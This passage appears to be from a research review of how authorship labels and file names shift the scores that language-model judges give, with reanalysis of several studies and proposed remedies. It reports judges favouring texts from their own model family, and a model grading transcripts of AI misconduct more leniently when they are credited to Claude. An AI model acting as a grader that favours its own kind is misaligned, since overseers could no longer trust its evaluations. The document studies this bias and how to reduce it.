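| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

Popov's main test compared the three AI names with the average of "Sergey" and the plain file, which had no name. The AI names scored 0.09 points lower with Sol and 0.20 lower with Argon, but 0.12 higher with Sonnet. Popov concludes that Sonnet prefers work labelled as AI to work labelled as human. The table doesn't support that conclusion, because Sonnet scored the AI names and "Sergey" the same on average, 0.25 points above the plain file. Compared with the two human names alone, the AI names scored 0.15 points lower with Sol, 0.22 lower with Argon and 0.02 higher with Sonnet.

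These effects are small on a scale of 10 but larger relative to the range of scores the judges gave, which all lay between 2.5 and 6.8. The largest score difference between two names on the same text was 0.39 points for Sol, 0.68 for Argon and 0.85 for Sonnet, all on the book extract. Sonnet's difference is 44% of the gap between its average scores for the best and worst of the four texts.

An average effect of 0.1 may come from larger changes in a few scores rather than a rise of 0.1 in every score. Sonnet gave one of three scores (3.5, 4.5 or 5.8) in 76% of its replies. If one reply in ten changed from 3.5 to 4.5, the average would rise by 0.1, but a single author's score would either stay the same or rise by a full point.

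### Ninety texts by the judges' own families

For the second study, Popov wrote thirty briefs, ten each for academic texts, general essays and reports. A model from each of the three families wrote a text for every brief, which gave 90 texts. Popov added two file names, one crediting "Catherine" and one ending in "_v2", and collected twelve scores for each combination, 25,920 in all.

| Judge | Own family's texts, no author named | Own name against rivals' names, on own family's texts | AI names against human names |
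|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

This time all three judges scored texts lower under AI names than under human ones. The penalty was small but very consistent, appearing in all 30 briefs with Sol and Argon and in 26 with Sonnet. A fourth model, Ling 3.0 Flash, had shown a penalty of 0.24 points in Popov's pilot run on human-written text.

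The first column measures self-preference when the texts carried no author's name. Popov predicted each score from how harsh the judge was in general and how well the writer did with the other judges, then took the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Sol and Argon favoured their own families by much more than any AI or human name moved their average scores, while Sonnet marked its own family down. Ansari and colleagues had found the reverse for the earlier Claude Sonnet 5 on medical answers, so the direction may not carry over between versions or tasks. The estimates also aren't independent, because with only three families, one judge's odd reaction to a rival's texts shifts the predictions for the others.

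Crediting a text to the judge's own family mattered much less. It added 0.16 points with Argon and almost nothing with the other two. On the human-written texts, where that credit was always false, its effect relative to crediting a rival ranged from −0.10 to +0.05. Chae and colleagues found a clearer preference when their prompts said "your own selection". A file name doesn't address the judge directly, and a model may not identify which name is its own, as Lehr and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Sonnet may have treated "Claude" as the name of another AI.

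Anthropic found an effect of similar size in its own test, reported in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The test used transcripts in which an AI had misled someone or acted without permission. Mythos 5.1 graded the same transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when the prompt named Claude as their source than when it named another leading model. It was the first Claude model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind. Anthropic gives only the average, which could hide larger differences between transcripts.

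### Steady and text-specific effects

Popov's texts show how much an average can hide. A label's effect on a particular text has two parts:

effect of label l on text t = steady effect of l + text-specific effect of l on t

The steady effect is the average over texts, and the text-specific effect is how far a given text departs from that average. The difference between Argon's scores for "Chen" and "Sergey" divides into these two parts as follows.

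| Text | "Chen" minus "Sergey" | Steady part | Text-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess overview | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Teaching assignment | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Exam answer | +0.24 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Book extract | −0.35 | −0.05 | −0.30 |

The name "Chen" lowered scores by only 0.05 points on average, but it raised the exam answer's score by 0.24 and lowered the book extract's by 0.35. Noise between repeats can't explain this difference, since the standard error for a single text was at most 0.04.

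The effect of its own family's name on Sonnet's scores varied even more. Relative to the rivals' names, "Claude" raised the exam answer's score by 0.75 points and lowered the book extract's by 0.56 and the chess overview's by 0.49. The average effect over the four texts was −0.10 points.

Variation on this scale also changes what counts as a significant average. Popov reports a standard error of 0.016 for Argon's −0.05 and a p-value of 0.003, but these figures describe the same four texts scored again. To predict the effect on a new text, the relevant spread is the one between texts. The four effects have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so their average has a standard error of

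0.25 ÷ √4 ≈ 0.12

and −0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. By the same calculation, only Argon shows a significant penalty for AI names in the first study. The second study avoids the problem by treating each brief as one observation.

Popov summarises the balance between the two parts as a share of variance:

steady share = variance of steady effects ÷ (variance of steady effects + variance of text-specific effects)

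The steady share measures how consistent the labels' effect is across texts, from 0%, where measuring the labels on one text would not help predict their effect on the next, to 100%, where a label would shift every text by the same amount. On the AI-written texts, the steady share was 64% for Sol (95% interval 59% to 70%), 18% for Sonnet (13% to 26%) and 63% for Argon (58% to 69%).

Measured in standard deviations, Sonnet's text-specific effects were about twice as large as its steady ones. For Sol and Argon, the text-specific effects were about three-quarters as large as the steady ones. Popov's claim that the text-specific bias is at least as large as the steady one therefore holds for Sonnet but not for Sol or Argon.

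The first study gave similar shares of 57%, 19% and 62%, but four texts are too few to make these reliable. Sonnet's steady effects had a standard deviation of 0.11, and its text-specific effects had one of 0.22. Averaging four unrelated effects of that size would give a standard deviation of 0.22 ÷ √4 = 0.11 by chance alone, so Sonnet may have had no steady effect in that study. Popov's preregistered method corrects for this by multiplying effects from different texts, which makes the chance variation cancel on average. The corrected estimate of Sonnet's share is −7.5%, with an interval from −21% to 84%, which is too wide to show whether Sonnet had a steady effect.

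### Would any other change have done the same?

Before attributing a difference to the author's name, a researcher has to rule out two other causes. One is random variation between runs of the same prompt. Popov's repeats deal with this well, because 95% of Sol's scores for a given text and name fell within about 0.3 points of their average. An average of 152 scores is therefore accurate to roughly 0.02 points.

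Averaging more repeats gives a more precise estimate of how a judge tends to score, but it can't remove the judge's slant. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models that score essays and found that the temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, but changing it hardly altered how harsh the judges were.

The other cause is that models react to almost any change in a prompt, as they did to the paraphrased medical questions. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each swap with a meaningless edit, usually a paraphrase that changes the same proportion of the text, because larger paraphrases can change more answers. On one of their medical questions, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of a model's answers, while paraphrasing 60% changed 14%.

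Yang and colleagues used this baseline to recheck a published finding that patients' gender and writing style affect models' medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than the paraphrase, and none of the five involved gender. Comparing the edits with repeated runs of an unchanged prompt would have been misleading, because 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded the variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 did not show a larger effect than the paraphrase.

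The baseline can still detect a real effect. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of another's. The baseline also detected a small, consistent slant when models had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female shifted the odds towards nurse. A null result is weaker evidence, since a paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly and so make the baseline too high.

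Judges are also sensitive to wording. When Yagubyan reworded the grading instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

Popov's results need the same check. "Document_from_Sergey.md" is longer than "Document.md", so its bonus may have nothing to do with the suggestion that a person wrote the text. The penalty for AI names would probably pass the check more easily. It comes from comparing file names of the same form, and the AI names lower scores in nearly all the briefs, whereas a haphazard reaction to wording should raise some scores and lower others.

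The text-specific effects are the most doubtful, because a haphazard reaction to wording would produce them too. Popov calls them a context-specific bias, and for Sonnet they make up 82% of the variance. They might show that Sonnet judges an author differently depending on the subject, but they might also appear if the file names contained random words. The "_v2" file name could have served as a meaningless edit, but none of the second study's registered hypotheses used it that way. A better test would use a dozen names such as "Document_copy.md" and "Document_Tuesday.md" to see whether the authors' names changed the evaluations of individual texts more than these did.

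### Pasted or uploaded

Popov queried the judge models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies. OpenRouter removes the names of uploaded files, so Popov wrote each name into the prompt above the text. To test whether this mattered, Popov also had Claude Opus open sessions with Sonnet and submit the exam answer in two ways.

| How Sonnet received the exam answer | No author named | "Claude" in the file name | Difference |
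|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, through OpenRouter | 3.56 | 4.25 | +0.69 |
| In the prompt, in a session opened by Opus | 5.57 | 5.58 | +0.01 |
| As an uploaded file, in a session opened by Opus | 4.77 | 4.49 | −0.28 |

Depending on the setup, the same label on the same text went with a large bonus, no change or a penalty. The score without any author's name varied by as much as 2 points between setups, about three times the largest label effect in the table. Popov attributes the changes to differences in the surrounding software, the tools available to the model and the other material in its context. This exploratory check used one text and one judge, so it can't show which result is typical. But the variation makes it risky to apply Popov's averages to a reviewing tool in which people upload files.

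Such a tool also writes a long analysis, whereas Popov's judges returned only a number. The extra reasoning might weaken the effect of a file name or give the name more chances to influence the result.

### How a quarter of a point becomes 38 percentage points

Pairwise choices are more sensitive than scores, so a 0.12-point penalty in scores can't be compared directly with the 34-point swing in choices between Queneau's stories and GPT-4's. A simple calculation shows how much more sensitive choices are.

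Suppose a judge compares many pairs of texts and always picks the one it would score higher. Without labels, the gap in score between the first text and the second averages zero and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Now suppose the label effect is 0.25 points. With the favoured label on the first text, every gap rises by 0.25. With the labels exchanged, every gap falls by 0.25. The judge picks the first text whenever the gap is above zero, so

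P(first text chosen) = Φ(shift ÷ standard deviation of the gaps)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. This gives Φ(0.5) = 69% under one arrangement and Φ(−0.5) = 31% under the other. A quarter of a point on the scale has become a swing of 38 percentage points.

The size of the swing depends on how closely matched the texts are, as these further calculations show.

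| Standard deviation of the gaps | Swing from a label effect of 0.12 | Swing from a label effect of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points (close pairs) | 37 percentage points | 68 |
| 0.5 points | 19 | 38 |
| 1 point (clear differences) | 10 | 20 |

Applying the same formula in reverse gives an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations of the gaps for the labels on the bus stories, or 0.22 points if the standard deviation was 0.5 points. This estimate is rough because the judges' preferences in that experiment were very one-sided for some styles, which doesn't fit a normal distribution well.

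*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding an irrelevant feature, such as a more assertive tone, reversed a judge's pairwise choices far more often than the order of its absolute scores.

Pairwise choice can also bring out small differences in quality that scores miss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs of responses that GPT-5 had scored equally, although one was better by a reference standard. Asked to compare the two directly, with a tie allowed, GPT-5 chose one 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of its answers were correct. The same sensitivity brings out small label effects. On a leaderboard of closely matched models, an effect the size of Popov's could change many verdicts.

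### Genre, model generation and the older results

The difference in format doesn't explain everything. Rospocher and colleagues also used absolute scores and AI-written texts, yet the AI label lowered their stories' beauty ratings by 0.70 on a ten-point range, more than five times Popov's penalty.

Genre may explain part of the gap. Popov's 90 texts include essays, syllabuses and travel plans but no fiction, and a judge has more freedom in rating the beauty of a story than the clarity of a report. The labels also differed, since a file name indicates authorship less strongly than a sentence in the instructions. The name "Chen" on an article about chess implies no political opinion, while "a person from China" on a statement about Taiwan does.

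Popov overstates the contrast with earlier work by comparing average differences of 0.1 to 0.3 points with the largest shift in the study by Saraf and colleagues, about 12% of the scale. Popov's largest difference on one text, 0.85 points, is not far below that shift.

Newer models may also react less to labels, but no study has given judges from both 2025 and late 2026 the same texts and labels, so the effects of model generation and genre can't be separated. Steady improvement isn't a safe assumption either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that replacing a judge can independently change the average score, the ranking of the texts and how finely the scores distinguish between them, and that a newer judge may be harsher or more lenient. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that newer and larger models were more self-consistent when checking summaries, but that result concerns random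 variation, and a judge can consistently favour a label. Running Sol, Sonnet and Argon on the bus stories, and the 2025 judges on Popov's files, would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the texts.

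## Why do labels move ratings, and when is it reasonable that they do?

A common explanation for the lower ratings under AI labels is that models learned the reaction from people. People do react to these labels, and in one large study they reacted about as strongly as the models that judged Queneau's stories. But no experiment has traced the models' reaction to their training. Wherever it came from, the reaction isn't necessarily a mistake, because knowing who wrote a text can help a judge estimate qualities that aren't apparent in the text. How much the source should count depends mainly on how much the judge can learn from the text alone.

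### Health answers credited to professionals or to AI

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people and models how much they trusted the same health information. They took 150 questions with answers by human professionals from an existing collection, and had GPT-4o write its own answers of similar length and format. A line above each answer attributed it, correctly or incorrectly, to human professionals or to artificial intelligence. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on thirteen qualities, including credibility, objectivity and clarity, and the trust score was the average.

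Forty people, nearly all without a medical background, read twelve answers each. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels.

| Who wrote the answer | Trust under the human label | Trust under the AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 | 0.14 |

The paper reports the label's effect as 0.23 standard deviations (p = 0.01) in one place and as an effect size of 0.39 (p < 0.001) in another. The smaller figure fits the published averages better. The human label participants saw was "Human Professionals", which also implied expertise, so a plain "human" label might have had a smaller effect.

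The real author had a larger effect than the label, and in the opposite direction. People trusted GPT-4o's answers 0.23 points more than the professionals'. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found the same two tendencies in a survey of 142 people. The paper also includes a 40-person eye-tracking study, but its design is very similar to the first experiment's and the two may be the same, so only the survey clearly adds evidence.

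Eight models then did the same task at temperature zero: GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B, a 70B Llama model, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2. All eight gave the answers higher trust ratings under the human label, and most of the differences were significant. All eight also rated GPT-4o's answers above the professionals'. The paper plots the models' gaps but doesn't give the numbers, so it establishes that the labels shift people's and models' ratings in the same direction, but not that the shifts are equally large.

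When a further test replaced the label with a meaningless "[TAG]", the models' ratings were closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label. Most of the gap therefore looks like a penalty for the AI label, although a prompt with an odd tag isn't quite the same as one with no label.

### Eye movements, attention and uncertainty

Eye tracking showed that people looked more at the label when it credited a human and more at the answer when it credited an AI. Sun and colleagues suggest that a human label reassures readers, while an AI label makes them examine the content.

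They compared these eye movements with the models' attention weights. When a model processes a token, it draws on information from the tokens before it, and the attention weights set how much each one contributes. In six open models, the researchers took the weights from the last layer at the moment of rating and calculated

log ratio = log[(attention to label ÷ tokens in label) ÷ (attention to answer ÷ tokens in answer)]

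The log ratio was above zero for every model and label, and higher under the human label. Sun and colleagues call this pattern label-dominant, but the ratio compares attention per token. If a 10-token label gets 5% of the attention and a 200-token answer gets 50%, the label gets twice as much per token and the log ratio is 0.69, even though the answer gets ten times as much in total.

The models were also less certain under AI labels. Sun and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one rating and rises as the probability spreads out:

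entropy = −Σ p(y) × log p(y), for ratings y from 1 to 5

The higher entropy under an AI label may be a side effect of the lower ratings. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability to a 4 and 5% to a 3, and an AI label changes these to 75% and 25%. The average rating falls from 3.95 to 3.75, and the entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.56 nats. The same shift in probability changes both numbers, so the higher entropy need not reflect separate uncertainty about AI.

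### Why attention weights don't establish a cause

The label swap shows that the label changes the rating, but the attention weights alone can't show how. A weight measures how much information passes from one token to another, but not what the information is or whether later steps use it. The label also came before the answer in this experiment, so by the last layer, the model's representation of the answer could already include information from the label. Attention to the answer could therefore carry the label's influence.

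Experiments on other tasks support this caution. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes tests in which removing the tokens with the most attention often changed the output little, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes changed it completely. In Sun and colleagues' own data, the "[TAG]" label often drew the most attention of the three, yet ratings under it were close to those under the human label. Sun and colleagues describe their internal measures as correlates, not as a causal explanation.

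A stronger test is to change something inside the model and check whether the rating changes too. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added prefixes such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" to answers, along with other cues, and recorded how the internal state of three open judges changed. They summarised each change as a direction, a list of numbers that can be added to the state or subtracted from it. Adding the direction while a judge rated an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the judge rated an answer with the cue restored the original score. Random directions of the same size had roughly a tenth of the effect. The researchers had fitted the directions to cases where a cue moved the score strongly, and they claim only that changing the state this way is enough to move scores, not that labels normally move scores this way.

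Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, show why the intervention is necessary. They found directions for "a source endorsed this answer" in several models. In three model families, removing the direction made the model 65 to 80 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer from the source. In Gemma 4, the direction tracked whether the prompt contained an endorsement, but changing it didn't reliably change the answer. An attention weight could likewise reflect a label without affecting the score.

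### Did models learn the reaction from people?

Like Haverals and Martin, Sun and colleagues suggest that models learned the reaction in training, either from text that criticises AI writing or from people's preferences between answers.

People do have this reaction. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) paired human texts with versions by GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In 16,200 responses, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, chose the more readable of two Wikipedia introductions, the better of two news summaries or the more persuasive of two paragraphs. The table shows how often they chose the text that a human had really written.

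| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 |

The abstract reports a preference of "over 30%" for text labelled human. That figure describes the gap between true and swapped labels, or roughly the relative increase of a third from the blind condition (48.8% to 64.8%). True labels raised the blind result by about 15 or 16 percentage points.

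The abstract also reports that the raters couldn't tell the texts apart. This holds for rephrasing and persuasion, where they guessed the human author correctly half the time, as expected by chance. On summaries they were right 56.9% of the time, which is too often to be chance with about 1,800 answers. The labels moved preferences just as much on the two tasks where raters couldn't tell the texts apart.

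These gaps also complicate the claim that models amplify human bias. Labels moved the ratings of Zhu and colleagues' human raters about as much as those of the models that judged Queneau's stories. The comparison is loose because the texts differed, but how much more labels sway models than people depends on which people are studied.

Labels can move people's ratings without moving models' ratings, which is evidence that models don't simply copy people. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. People rated the fallacious comments at 3.35 when they were labeled as human-written, 2.53 when they were labeled as AI-written, and 2.40 when they had no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated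 the same comments under the same labels, and their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels after correction for multiple comparisons.

The effect also differed in form, since people in that study gave a bonus for human authorship, whereas the models in Sun and colleagues' study mostly seem to have penalised AI. Human reactions to AI authorship are not always negative, either. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers who believed a language model had written a research abstract rated it clearer and more comprehensive. A model trained on human reactions could therefore have learned different responses for different tasks, which makes the explanation more plausible but also harder to refute.

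Preference data is also an incomplete explanation because raters who compare answers for training usually see two model answers, with neither labelled as human. Zhu and colleagues warn that such raters may reward answers that seem human. That would teach a model how to write, but wouldn't obviously teach it to mark down text labelled as AI.

A model could also learn to follow sources without absorbing any prejudice. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on an artificial task with one informative source and one useless source, then rewarded it equally for following either. The network began to follow even the useless source. Rewarding models for doing what a prompt suggests might therefore make them respond to labels in general, although this wouldn't explain why AI labels lower ratings.

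### How to test the explanation

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examined over 30 biases similar to those in human decisions by swapping fine-tuning data between models. Models with the same initial training (pretraining) had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that three such biases were stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The results are compatible, because later training can strengthen a tendency that pretraining created. Neither study tested source labels, but the same swap could help show which stage of training produces their effect.

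Applying the swap to the AI penalty would show whether the penalty follows the pretrained model or the fine-tuning data. To test preference data, researchers could train two copies of a model on ratings of the same texts, one set from raters who saw human and AI labels and the other from raters who saw none. If the penalty comes from human preferences, the first copy should show a larger one. To test pretraining, they could add many documents that praise AI writing to the pretraining data and check whether the penalty shrinks.

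### The source as evidence of quality

Suppose a judge wants to estimate the true quality of a text. Its reading of the text is informative but imperfect, and it also knows how good texts from that source usually are. The best estimate combines the two:

estimate = w × (quality read from the text) + (1 − w) × (average quality of that source)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

τ is the standard deviation of true quality among texts from the same source, and σ is the standard deviation of the judge's error when it reads a text. The weight w is the share of the estimate that comes from the reading. If the source is very consistent (small τ), its average is a good guide, so w is low. If the judge reads accurately (small σ), w is close to 1 and the source hardly matters. The formula assumes that quality and errors follow normal distributions.

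Two labels on the same text leave the reading unchanged, so the label effect is

label effect = (1 − w) × (difference between the sources' averages)

The table assumes that τ = 1, the two sources average 6 and 5, and the judge's reading of the text is 7. The last two rows show the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) if each source supplies half the texts.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
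|---|---|---|
| w | 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 |
| Estimate, better source | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Estimate, weaker source | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Label effect | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Typical error with the label | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Typical error without it | 0.46 | 0.98 |

A judge that reads well should thus move its rating by 0.2 points for a one-point difference between sources, and a judge that reads badly should move it by 0.8. The label also reduces the second judge's error much more.

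The formula gives several ways to check whether a real label effect could be reasonable. One is whether the effect's direction matches the difference between the sources. In Sun and colleagues' study, people and models trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals', yet the AI label lowered their trust. For these answers, the label moved ratings in the wrong direction. The penalty could still be defensible if AI answers contain more errors that readers can't spot, since readers may trust an inaccurate answer.

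The effect should also be the same for every text of a given kind. The effect of the name "Claude" in Popov's file names did not meet this condition, since the name raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores for an exam answer and lowered them for a book extract. These effects would fit the formula only if Claude were much better than its rivals at answering economics exam questions and much worse at writing popular books.

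Finally, a label's effect should grow with its source's reliability. Guo and colleagues tested whether it does by giving two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, four-option multiple-choice questions and telling them how often a predictor was right and which answer it favoured. They measured the change in that answer's log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model chooses it. If the predictor is right with probability r and its mistakes are spread evenly, the correct change is log(3r ÷ (1 − r)), which is zero at 25%, the accuracy of guessing. Between 5% and 95% accuracy, the change should have increased by 5.89, but it increased by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models also moved towards the predictor's answer when it was no better than chance. Even "my dog thinks the answer is (X)" raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average, enough to turn a 50% probability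 into 88%. Larger judges may do better than these very small models.

### A rule that can be checked in the text

A judge can tell whether an abstract stays under 200 words from the text alone, so both its error and the label effect should be close to zero. By this standard, models were wrong to change their answers about whether a story avoided the letter e based on a label.

Language models are bad at counting, which is a reason to count words or letters with a short program that can do it exactly. When a judge's own count is unreliable, a careful author's record is some evidence that the author kept the rule, but relying on the author makes sense only when checking is difficult, and the program makes it easy.

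### A factual claim that can't be checked

A health answer may state how often a drug causes a side effect. A judge without access to the evidence can't tell from the prose whether the number is right, so σ is large and the source should count for a lot. The judge can reasonably prefer a pharmacist's answer to an anonymous one, and would make more mistakes if it ignored the difference.

Labels can be false, since anyone can type "written by a pharmacist". Kumar and Chopra gave eight models trivia questions with a note saying that a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of them, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model had otherwise got right, although the models had no evidence beyond the note that the source was verified. The two models that Guo and colleagues tested even moved slightly towards answers attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

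The possibility of forgery makes a label less informative but not useless. Suppose labels are right with probability r and the two sources are equally common. The difference in average quality between texts with the two labels is (2r − 1) times the real difference. If three-quarters of labels are right, the difference halves, so the 0.8 points in the example fall to about 0.4. If only half are right, the labels should have no effect. A label that the organisation running the judge has checked can therefore count for much more than one that the author supplied.

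A reviewer can tell from a scientific paper whether its conclusions follow from its data, but not whether the laboratory recorded that data carefully, so the laboratory's track record may be relevant to the second question. One overall score combines both judgments, which makes it hard to say how much a university's name should influence it.

### An argument to be judged on its merits

Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on who wrote the argument, so an authorship label is no reason to rate its logic differently. Yet in Nahar and colleagues' study, labeling comments as human-written raised people's ratings of fallacious comments, while hardly changing their ratings of sound ones.

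A critic could answer that judging arguments is hard. Even experts often disagreed about the fallacies in the collection that Nahar and colleagues used, so σ may be large. And if a proof is too long to follow in full, the fact that a respected mathematician wrote it is evidence that it is correct.

An author's reputation is a poor reason for a judge to give a proof a higher score, even when it is a good reason for a reader to believe the proof. Someone who asks for an assessment of the argument usually knows the author's reputation already and wants to learn something new. If the judge includes the reputation in its score, the reader will count it twice. A judge that can't follow a step can report that instead of relying on the reputation.

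### A stereotype about a group

The formula applies equally to an expert's record and a student's nationality. If essays by one group average a point lower, the formula lowers the estimate for every member of that group. The strongest argument for using such labels is that ignoring real differences in averages makes the estimates less accurate.

When the judge can read the essay, however, using the label improves accuracy only slightly. At σ = 0.5, if the group averages differ by one point, using the label reduces the typical error only from 0.46 to 0.45, but a student from the lower-scoring group gets 0.2 points less than a student from the other group for the same essay. The judge is also unlikely to have accurate estimates of the group averages, and its estimates may come from stereotypes in its training text. DeepSeek gave a rating of zero to a statement on Taiwan attributed to "a person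 from China", and its explanation concerned the opinion such a person should hold rather than the quality of the statement.

If the text were much harder to judge, using the label would improve accuracy more, and the case against it would have to rest on fairness. A grade is supposed to reflect what a student did. Lowering it because of what others in the same group did penalises the student for something they can't change by writing better. If teachers then use those grades to update their view of the group, the lowered grades help sustain the penalty.

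## What can be done when a model serves as grader or reviewer?

Whoever runs a model as a judge controls its prompt, so the simplest remedy is to leave the author's identity out of the prompt. This removes added labels, but the text itself may still contain clues to its author. Other remedies, such as instructing or retraining the judge, each address only part of a label's effect.

### Removing names, file names and other metadata

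A label can't influence a model's evaluation if it isn't in the input. Before sending a text to the model, a school or journal can delete the title page, change the file name and clear the document's stored properties. Popov converted documents to plain Markdown because formats such as PDF carry more hidden information, and recommends scrambling any metadata that remains.

Giving every text the same neutral file name is safer than giving each a random one, because random names might raise some scores and lower others. If a shared name affects all scores equally, it can't change the ranking, though it may still affect some texts differently from others. If the author's credentials are relevant, as with a pharmacist's claim about side effects, a person can consider them after the model has rated the text.

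### Why the author may still be recognisable

Removing the names from a paper does not always hide who wrote it. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave two models a paper's title and abstract and asked which of five researchers had written it. They used more than 12,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. In the main test, the correct answer was the paper's last author, and the other four were usually researchers on similar topics, found through the databases Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex.

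| Who guessed | Where the four wrong names came from | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Any source | 20% |
| Twenty graduate researchers | Similar topics | 11% |
| Llama 3 70B | Similar topics (OpenAlex) | 37.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Similar topics (Semantic Scholar) | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Similar topics (Semantic Scholar) | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Any field | 68.5% |

Gloire and Mitra describe Qwen as nearly four times as accurate as the human researchers, but it was only about twice as accurate as chance. The researchers made 100 guesses, all on machine-learning papers, and ranked the true author last 39% of the time. The human result is a poor baseline because people who know a field shouldn't do worse than chance, and something in the task or the scoring may have lowered their accuracy.

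The models probably relied on each candidate's usual research topics, since Qwen's accuracy rose sharply when the wrong names came from other fields. Fame mattered little, as the model's shortlist of about two names included the paper's most-published author 54% of the time and its least-published author 52% of the time, compared with 40% for two names picked at random. Gloire and Mitra say they excluded clues from writing style, but the models read the original abstracts, which kept the authors' wording.

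Gloire and Mitra tried to rule out memory by using papers published after the models were trained. They removed papers with matching preprints from before 2024, and a manual check of 200 of the rest found an earlier version of only one. They say both models' training data ends in 2023. That date may be too early for Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024, but Llama 3, released five months earlier, did nearly as well.

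Choosing from a list of five names was easier than identifying the author of a real submission. When Gloire and Mitra let models name authors freely, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. But a reviewing model would see the full paper and its references, and one with web access might find a preprint. The study also didn't measure whether guessing the author changes a rating.

A judge may also recognise its own writing, and changing the wording only partly helps. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer questions about long passages, then choose between their own answer and another model's. Replacing two words in a judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it, and less likely to choose it when it was wrong. The same edits had much less effect when neither answer was the judge's, so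 lower answer quality doesn't explain the result.

Mahbub and Feng expected a fuller disguise to work better, so they had each judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own style. Instead, the judges recognised their own answers more often and favoured them more. With the style equalised, the answers differed mainly in content, and the judge tended to favour the option it had chosen earlier. Hiding the author can't correct a judge's error about which answer is right. Rewriting also makes no sense when the judge has to rate the quality of the writing.

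### Machine-readable marks on AI text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to put machine-readable marks in their output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. These marks can stay in a text after someone removes the names. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems that were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output.

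A missing mark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. The duty doesn't cover source code, very short sequences or help with standard editing, and nobody has to label content from before 2 August.

None of the label swaps described so far tested whether a judge reacts to such marks. An editor who needs to know whether AI produced a text can check for the mark with separate software and keep the result out of the judge's prompt.

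A separate rule requires organisations to visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text or has editorial control over it. A model that searches for documents could read these labels, and Abolghasemi and colleagues found that similar labels changed which documents models cited.

### Telling the judge to ignore the author

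An instruction to ignore the author is easy to add, but the evidence for it is discouraging. In Lehr and colleagues' experiment, telling models to be neutral barely weakened their preference for their assigned identity. A judge told to ignore the author might just stop mentioning the author, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with its political role, so the instruction's effect has to be checked in the ratings rather than the rationales.

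### Scoring by rubric

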